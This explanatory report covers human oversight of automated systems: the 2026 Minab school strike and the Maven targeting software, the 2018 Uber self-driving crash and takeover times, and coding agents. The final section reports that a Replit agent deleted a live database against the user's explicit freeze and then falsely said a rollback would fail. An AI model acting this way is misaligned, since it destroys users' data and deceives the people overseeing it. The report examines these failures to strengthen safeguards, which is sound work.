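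## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The mistake was to misidentify a building, whereas the reported mistakes in Gaza were about men's identities. Satellite images had shown for years that the building was a school. American officers were not under attack when they drew up their target list, and because the United States planned to strike first, its leaders controlled the timing.

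US forces had prepared their targets with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir, and people soon asked whether AI was partly to blame. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November.

### From intelligence record to launch

Lavender, as Israeli officers described it, scored people. Maven does much more than that. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, explains that it combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture from which staff plan and run an operation. The military calls the sequence from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. With Maven in the middle, it runs roughly like this:

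1. Intelligence agencies keep records of sites, including where each one is and what it is for.
2. Staff feed potential targets into Maven along with other data.
3. Maven helps them turn these into a list of proposed targets, partly by assessing how well each one fits the operation's objectives.
4. Specialists in intelligence and imagery review the targets, as do lawyers.
5. A commander approves the strike and a crew launches the weapon.

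Staff in earlier wars needed hours to prepare target lists. Officials said that, before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this work in several minutes.

Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, describes a video Palantir posted in March, in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed Maven identifying potential targets and moving them into a queue for military leaders to consider. Stanley said people had previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems. In May, he told Congress that his office was supplying AI to the combatant commands, which run military operations (Stanley, 2026, *Science and Technology Posture Hearing*). Michael Kurilla, a retired general who used to lead US Central Command, said the command had built a system able to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his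 successor was using it against Iran. All these statements come from people who promoted the technology, so they are good evidence of how fast it works but not of how often it is right.

Several unnamed sources told Lyngaas that AI tools such as Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders during the war. His report does not establish which steps Claude performed or how its results reached the people reviewing targets.

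According to these accounts, Maven is a decision-support system, and the targets it proposes must be approved before they are struck. If one building on a list of 1,000 targets is doubtful, withholding approval is usually a safe default, because a commander can strike the other 999 and come back to it. But planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which gave them a reason not to leave too many targets for later.

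### The deaths at the school

Iranian officials put the number of dead between 168 and 180, mostly girls aged 7 to 12, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, which also quoted a journalist who objected that every figure came from the Iranian regime. That objection is now much weaker. The research group Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how its staff recorded the victims' names and ages from public information, and gives a figure of more than 100 schoolchildren killed. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175 dead. The exact total is still uncertain, but the independent figures leave little doubt that more than 100 children died.

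President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the Minab school strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. By early March, a preliminary US military investigation had found that American forces carried out the strike.

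### An error at least six years old

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch, brightly painted walls and playground markings. An American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the military's main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility in February 2026.

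Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* reports that Central Command officers used outdated defence intelligence data to generate the coordinates. Officers may also have had a more recent chance to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old target information.

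Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The base may explain why planners were interested in the area, but not why they aimed at a building that had been walled off from the base for about nine years.

It is not publicly known how long the commander or his staff spent on the school. But the Pentagon had at least six years after the analyst's note to correct the record, and doing so didn't require quick reactions or any understanding of AI.

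### AI's unproven role

The best evidence against the way people used Maven comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who told Bloomberg anonymously that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. If the officials are right, this was automation bias.

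Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because a program can work as its contract specifies while its users believe it does more.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| People make every lethal decision | Official statement by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth |
| Maven identifies potential targets and queues them for military leaders | Public demonstration by Stanley |
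| Claude helped flag potential targets during the war | Unnamed sources quoted by Lyngaas |
| Staff fed the school into Maven, and it emerged as a recommended first-day target | Unnamed officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times |
| Some staff expected Maven to catch outdated information | The same officials |
| Claude processed information about the school | Inference from its reported use elsewhere in the war |

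Many news outlets, including Hindustan Times in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, have repeated the claim about overreliance from Bloomberg's report without independently confirming it. When three senators called for an investigation of AI's part in the strike, Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* noted that nothing the senators released independently established the failures.

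AI's role in the strike therefore remains unproven. The false classification came from a database, and Maven passed it on. To show that AI contributed to the deaths, investigators would have to establish that someone working without it would probably have noticed the school. This is uncertain because part of the work that Maven shortened was assessing how well each target fitted the operation's objectives, and a Revolutionary Guard naval site fitted them very well. An officer could have spent an hour on that question without learning that children were in the building. But slower work by more people creates more chances for someone to look at a recent photograph. Overreliance on Maven probably made the mistake harder to catch, but the uncorrected record and the lack of a new check of the site seem to be the more important causes.

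After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. However, it can only compare information it receives, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system. The function could also give staff a better reason to leave the checking to Maven.

### Who was left to check

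The Pentagon had teams that looked for civilians near a target. The Biden administration expanded this work after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Hegseth then dismantled most of it. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut some of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 staff in total, and that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

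No one from these teams reviewed the school before the strike. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

To illustrate what the cuts meant for a large attack, suppose there are 1,000 targets and a basic review takes one hour per target. Ten people working ten hours a day would need ten days, and one person would need 100. If staff reviewed only the 200 sites with the oldest records, ten people would need two days and one person would still need 20. Software can easily sort records by age, and this would have moved the school towards the front of the queue if the database recorded when someone had last verified a site, not just when someone had last opened the file.

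### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on weapons and autonomy is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. The directive does not specify what level of judgement is appropriate. This lets the Pentagon apply it to weapons ranging from missile defence batteries to drones, but also makes a breach hard to prove.

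A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by a person easily satisfies this requirement. The directive is about how weapons are designed and used, so the more natural reading is that it doesn't cover Maven, which is separate software for planning and decision support. One could argue that it does, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out potential targets to an operator, but those are functions of a weapon system.

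Members of Congress appear to read it that way too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The extension has not happened. Lyngaas reported in May that the 2023 version was still in force. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House passed its defence bill in July, while Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war.

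A separate bill, introduced in July by two Democrats and a Republican, would apply more directly to AI-enabled weapons. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, would also require the Pentagon to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending such a use of force.

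The verification rule might not have saved the school. The school's false classification did not come from AI, so a commander could have argued that the rule did not apply. If it did apply, the old military database would have counted as a source other than AI and confirmed the mistake. The bill would do more good if it required the second source to be recent and independent of the first, whether or not it used AI. A new satellite photograph would qualify even if software had helped interpret it.

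### "Humans make decisions"

Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official said in a statement to CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with software. The law of armed conflict partly supports this, because it makes commanders responsible for taking feasible steps to limit civilian casualties whatever technology they use. It sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US military's top officers, pointed out that people also depend on the quality of their data.

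On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on the humanitarian effects of military AI (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses argued that requiring a person's approval may not ensure that people really control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

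The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hegseth's statement is about who authorises a strike, and nothing published about Minab contradicts it. The witnesses asked whether that person is in a position to refuse for good reasons. Minab supports their concern, because people approved the target without knowing what it was. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the approvers had the causal power to stop the strike but lacked epistemic access to the target's identity. The same would be true if AI had played no part, so the case shows that human approval can fail but not that AI caused the failure.

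Hegseth's answer is also incomplete by his own account of the technology. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that he told senators AI gives the military an advantage in "targeting cycles". If AI shortens the cycle, officials who rely on human decisions as the safeguard should be able to show how much time people still have to make them. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average is not the time officers had for each decision, because they had prepared many of the targets in advance, but the total gives some idea of how many files they must have handled in the days before.

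### Nine months of review

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since. In September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* then reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. On 20 October, Hegseth said the investigation was still going on, in an exchange transcribed by Rupar (2026). On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru, citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still not been given.

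The review therefore seems to have established much of what happened, but outsiders can't check its findings. This matters most for the claims about AI. To decide whether the staff's reliance on Maven was reasonable, an investigator would need to know what the software displayed about the school, which records each reviewer opened and how long they spent on them. If the system did not log these things, even a full investigation may never settle the question. The Pentagon's inspector general reported on the civilian-harm programme in May, and the three senators want inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine AI's part in the strike. As late as November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting.

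Assigning responsibility is harder than identifying causes. The officials described a build-up of small failures. That account is probably accurate, but it can leave nobody to blame. If the approving commander had no reason to doubt the record, more of the responsibility lies with the people who left the analyst's note in a separate system, cut the review teams and set the schedule. If he knew of the warnings that CNN's sources described, he bears more of it.

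A United Nations fact-finding mission went further in September. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. The finding is not binding, though it could support a later case in an international court. The White House dismissed it and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. In Congress, the Republican Thomas Massie included the strike in articles of impeachment against Hegseth, as The Korea Times' *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?* (2026) explains. The House voted 211–204 to send them to a committee, which effectively blocked them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did a Pentagon official tell reporters before Pete Hegseth’s briefing?*

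A review can bring the families at most an admission and some money. The Pentagon admitted its mistake in Kabul within three weeks and later offered the relatives payments. By September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for Minab, so the parents there had no official finding to base a claim on. Families of American soldiers killed in the same war have been told more. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that in mid-November a general briefed at least three of the families of the six soldiers killed in Kuwait on 1 March. One briefing lasted about three hours, and several relatives still felt that nobody had been held to account.

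Correcting target data is the most urgent part of the review because it can still save lives. The Pentagon reported hitting 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the war, about 12,000 of them after the first day. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 of those later targets had a record as wrong as the school's, about 12 more such sites were among them. Once staff knew that an old record had led to the deaths in Minab, they could have set aside every target with an equally old record and checked a new photograph before the next strike. This could have protected people living near those targets before investigators decided who was to blame or whether AI had played a part.

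## Drivers and remote staff supervising automated cars

The record that led to the strike on the school in Minab had been wrong for years before anyone fired, but a person supervising an automated car may have only seconds to correct its mistakes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat, with working brakes and steering, and her job was to take over if the software failed.

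The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software and travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

### Six seconds in Tempe

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
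|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar, classifies her as a vehicle outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the SUV's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
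| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the SUV's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The SUV hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and often treated her as stationary. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, 4.4 seconds passed between the first detection and the software registering an emergency.

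Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software held back hard braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert her that the delay had begun. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding a set limit, about three quarters of the SUV's maximum braking. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually, so Uber relied most on the operator in emergencies where she was warned only after the delay.

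The SUV left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds, or no later than about two seconds before impact. This estimate is cautious. At full braking the SUV needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it covered in just over a second at its travelling speed, so slightly later braking might have been enough. On either figure, the alert sounded too late for the driver to stop in time.

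The time condition from the first section shows how much looking at the road mattered. The operator began to steer about one second after she looked up, so she needed roughly that long to notice, judge and act. With the same reaction time, she would have had nearly a second to spare, even by the cautious estimate, if she had been watching when the road straightened. If she had waited for the alert, she would have reacted 0.8 seconds after the impact.

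The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had also removed protections that did not depend on the driver. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to record events and could also warn the driver. The Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with those systems switched on. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic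 braking avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham, a British research centre, re-created the crash on a test track with a dummy and found that the same model either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers usually measure takeover time in a simulator. The simulated car drives itself until it asks the driver to take over or an obstacle appears, and takeover time is counted from then until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but it varied from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between experimental conditions. Holding a phone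 or tablet added an average of 1.33 seconds. People took over about a second faster the second time, which suggests that experiments with repeated trials underestimate how long a surprised driver needs.

In the conditions where drivers were supposed to keep monitoring the road, as in Tempe, the mean was 2.14 seconds. An operator who took that long would have been too late if they had only the 1.9 seconds after the curve, but not if they had seen Herzberg when the radar first detected her, which would have given them 3.5 seconds. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have coped is therefore reasonable, but the margin was small. Uber's operators should have been somewhat faster than the average participant, because their instructions were to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

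Drivers who are under no pressure take much longer to take over. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers either to read a newspaper or to monitor the system until it prompted them to take over in a non-emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The newspaper readers were slower and varied more.

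Zhang and colleagues found that people who have more time to take over use more of it, for example to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so the 25-second figure does not show how long a driver needs in an emergency. A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, also found longer takeover times when drivers had more time available. However, the reviews disagree about urgency, which was associated with faster takeovers in the first and slower ones in the second. Designers should therefore be wary of assuming that a more urgent alarm will always produce a faster response.

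Designers should be especially wary of designing for the average driver. Suppose 1,000 drivers are asked to take control seven seconds before a collision. If 990 of them respond in three seconds and ten respond in twelve, the mean is 3.1 seconds and ten cars crash. If better alarms cut the response time of the 990 to two seconds, the mean falls by almost a third, but ten cars still crash. For this reason, Eriksson and Stanton criticise research that bases design on mean or median response times.

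Published averages also leave out some of the most dangerous cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies exclude participants who never respond, and that real accidents may come from extremes such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They found that response times tend to vary more in conditions where the average is slow, so the average gives some information about the slowest drivers. But they warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

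### Holding the wheel without knowing the road

A driver taking over from an automated car can have both hands on the wheel and still not know that a motorcycle is in the next lane. In a simulator experiment with 60 people aged 20 to 76, 90% of heavily distracted drivers had their hands and feet in position after six to seven seconds. They took 12 to 15 seconds to also glance at the mirror and speedometer, which the researchers treated as signs that they understood the situation. Another experiment gave people either four or six seconds to put down a tablet game and resume driving. Those given four seconds looked at 29% of the places where a hazard might emerge, compared with 47% for those given six.

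A "user in charge" is someone who does not have to drive while the system is on but must be able to take over when asked. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* reports that studies have found drivers take from three to 20 seconds to regain awareness. Simple perception comes back quickly, but tasks that require more thought take longer.

A fast takeover can be a bad sign. In the review of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving and moderately more crashes. Haste may have caused some of these crashes, but dangerous scenarios also tend to make drivers react quickly and brake or swerve hard, so the correlation does not show that slower drivers would have been safer. Still, a manufacturer cannot demonstrate safety with takeover times alone.

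### Ten seconds, then an automatic stop

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake cars on motorway-type roads. The driver may stop watching the road but must respond to a takeover request. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes these as among the first systems on sale to which a driver can safely hand over control. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

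A handover works like this:

1. The car reaches a situation that the system cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway, and asks the driver to take over.
2. Films and anything else on the car's built-in screens switch off, as a UNECE amendment explains. UNECE is the UN commission that administers the regulation.
3. The car keeps driving while it waits. Except after a severe failure, it must give the driver at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself.
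4. If the driver doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a halt. The regulation calls this a minimum risk manoeuvre.

If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve without waiting for anyone. The driver gets ten seconds to take over in planned handovers and when the car can cope with the problem in the meantime. To help prevent emergencies, the original text of the regulation, reproduced by Lexploria, also requires the car to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle in front, calculated as the car's speed multiplied by a set time gap.

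Under Regulation 157, the car stops if the driver does nothing, whereas the car in Tempe carried on towards Herzberg when its operator did nothing. Stopping automatically protects drivers who respond slowly or not at all, such as those who are asleep, much better than a louder alarm would. It helps less when drivers respond within three seconds and take control before they understand the traffic. Ten seconds is in the middle of the British report's range for regaining awareness, so some drivers will take over too early, and the automatic stop does not protect them from their own mistakes.

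The original rules limited these systems to 60 km/h, which in practice confined them to traffic jams. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists the changes that governments later adopted, including a maximum speed of 130 km/h and provisions for changing lanes and for minimal risk manoeuvres. These changes took effect in January 2023 as part of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*. In the ten seconds after it asks for help, a system must drive competently for about 170 metres at the original top speed and about 360 metres at the new one.

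### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in its lane causes annoyance in a traffic jam, but on a fast motorway at night the driver behind may not realise in time that it is stationary. At 130 km/h, that driver travels 36 metres per second and would reach a car stopped 150 metres ahead in about four seconds. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but requires the car to change lanes when something may be wrong with it.

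Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and moved the car towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here the car needed to stay where it was. The software did not request remote help before moving the car, so no remote worker could have prevented the dragging by responding.

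A fixed fallback can therefore fail for the same reason the car needed it, because the software has misunderstood the car's surroundings. Designers can reduce this risk by making the car check for people close to it before it moves again and stay put if the sensor results are unclear, although staying put is more dangerous than moving when the car is on a railway crossing.

### Remote staff as advisers

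A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over. Waymo, the American company that runs the best-known service, divides the work by urgency. The car brakes, steers and avoids collisions by itself. If the way ahead is unclear, for example because cones seem to block every lane, the car can send a question to a remote worker, who views its camera feeds and answers or suggests a route. Waymo says its software stays in control and can reject the suggestion.

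The remote worker is spared the worst part of the Tempe operator's job, which was watching for hours in case something happened. The worker receives a specific question while the car is waiting or moving slowly. If the car waits for an answer, this is an approval gate, and the car stays still by default. The worker can then take 20 seconds to understand a picture if necessary, provided the car has stopped somewhere safe.

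The division of work between cars and remote staff failed during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo taxis stopped at junctions with dark traffic lights and blocked other traffic. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm this first. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the slow answers added to the congestion.

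A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. If 1,000 taxis each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the company needs just over eight workers. If a power cut raises the rate to ten questions an hour, it needs more than 83. With 20 on shift, it could answer fewer than a quarter of the questions, and the other cars would wait at junctions where fire engines may need to pass. Average response times on ordinary days would not reveal this weakness, just as average takeover times do not show how slow the slowest drivers are.

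Companies can hire more remote staff or reduce the number of requests they handle. If hundreds of cars send requests to confirm whether to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, one person can answer for the whole district. This replaces individual approvals with a limit set in advance, which saves time, but one wrong answer then affects every car.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to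 take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

The legal aftermath in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. No engineer or manager faced charges for the braking delay, the disabled Volvo systems or the removal of the second employee. However, Uber did settle with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

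However, the operator had far more control than the people Elish is most concerned about. She could see the road, the brakes worked, and Uber had trained her and forbidden her to use a phone. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power and could have gained epistemic access by looking up. An operator who watched the road but reacted half a second too late would be a much clearer case of a moral crumple zone.

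Her self-control is harder to judge. The NTSB calls her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the loss of attention that comes from supervising a machine that rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. Uber knew that some operators broke the phone rule, because it had caught 18 of them on its in-car cameras between April 2017 and February 2018. Yet it seldom reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked hers. This does not excuse watching television at 44 mph, but Uber could have predicted her lapse and did little to prevent it.

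The accident investigators spread responsibility more widely than the courts did. They named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. They also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly impaired by drugs. Elish's argument therefore fits the punishment better than it fits the investigators' conclusions. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, used a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds, and removed the one-second delay.

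## Software agents that take actions which cannot be undone

A software agent is a language model connected to tools that let it change things outside the conversation, such as files, databases, email accounts and payment systems. The user sets a goal, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out. Unlike the operator in Tempe, who could have watched the same road as the car she was supervising, the user often cannot see what the agent is about to do and may learn of an action only after it has taken effect.

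### From a goal to a chain of tool calls

Most agents run in a loop, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* traces back to early research on combining reasoning with actions:

1. The model reads the goal and the record of what has happened so far. It then writes a tool call, which is a request to do something specific, such as search a database.
2. The software around the model, called the harness, checks whether the agent may use that tool. It may also ask the user to approve the call.
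3. The tool runs, and its result goes back to the model.
4. The model chooses the next call in light of the result, and continues until it treats the task as finished.

An agent's permissions are set in the harness and in the systems that its tools connect to. Using a better model may lead to better actions, but it does not change those permissions.

Whether someone can undo an agent's action depends on what it changes. If an agent spoils a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version, the user can restore the old one in seconds, but customer records deleted without a backup are lost. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists everyday agents that issue refunds, trigger payments and publish posts. Recovering money requires the recipient's cooperation, and people may have read a post before the company takes it down. The agent's request may not show whether the action can be undone, since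 a one-line request can reach a live bank account.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his online community for software entrepreneurs. He used Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, and SFist (2025) reports that he had told it to show him all proposed changes first. He had also declared a "code and action freeze" and, by his own account on SaaStr, given eleven warnings in capital letters.

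The agent nevertheless deleted the production database, which held the app's live data on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin dated the deletion to 17 July in a post the next day, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. He says the agent issued the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty.

None of the published accounts mentions Lemkin being prompted before the deletion. Tom's Hardware describes him discovering it afterwards and asking the agent what had happened. He hadn't known that his experimental version and the live version shared a database. With no warning, he had no decision window, so a stop button of the kind Article 14 of the AI Act requires would not have helped him.

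The deletion went ahead without Lemkin's approval, despite his freeze. The freeze was only an instruction in the text the model read, and neither the harness nor the database enforced it as an approval gate.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved state, would not work. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Vanlightly says Lemkin recovered his data by rolling back, while Fortune (2025) says he recovered it "manually". The deletion was therefore reversible, but only for a limited time, because Replit can return a database to any moment within a set window, according to Neon, the company that then hosted Replit's development databases. If Lemkin had believed the agent until that window closed, the data could have been lost permanently.

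News reports also repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but that statement is weak evidence of why it deleted the data. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent's account of its own behaviour may be incomplete or wrong, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within days.

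| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent could alter live data | Separate databases for development and production |
| The user could not tell the databases apart | A redesigned screen that distinguishes them |
| The agent gave false information about recovery | Access to Replit's documentation |
| The user could not discuss plans without risking changes | A planning mode in which the agent cannot edit code |

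Replit (2025) announced the new screen and the access to documentation on 1 August, and Tessl later reported that the planning mode was available. Lemkin objected that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze. Separating the databases gives much stronger protection because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Under its current rules, Replit does not let the agent modify production data and lets it read that data only through a read-only copy.

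Replit still requires approval for changes to the structure of the live database when the user publishes a new version. It flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test them on a temporary copy. But this protection depends on the user reading the prompt, because if they rename a column and do not confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the data in it.

### Approving by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve every file edit and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

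Reviewers can approve most commands and still be careful. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, though many may have done so because they wanted something different, not because the plan was dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

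The low overall figure may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. The drop within sessions is harder to dismiss because the setting was equally artificial throughout, though the drop could also appear if the people with the longest sessions were less careful to start with.

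Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Experienced users seem to do this more. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber puts the figure for experienced users at over 40%. Some of them may have learned when the agent is reliable, but they no longer have an approval step to protect them when the agent is unreliable.

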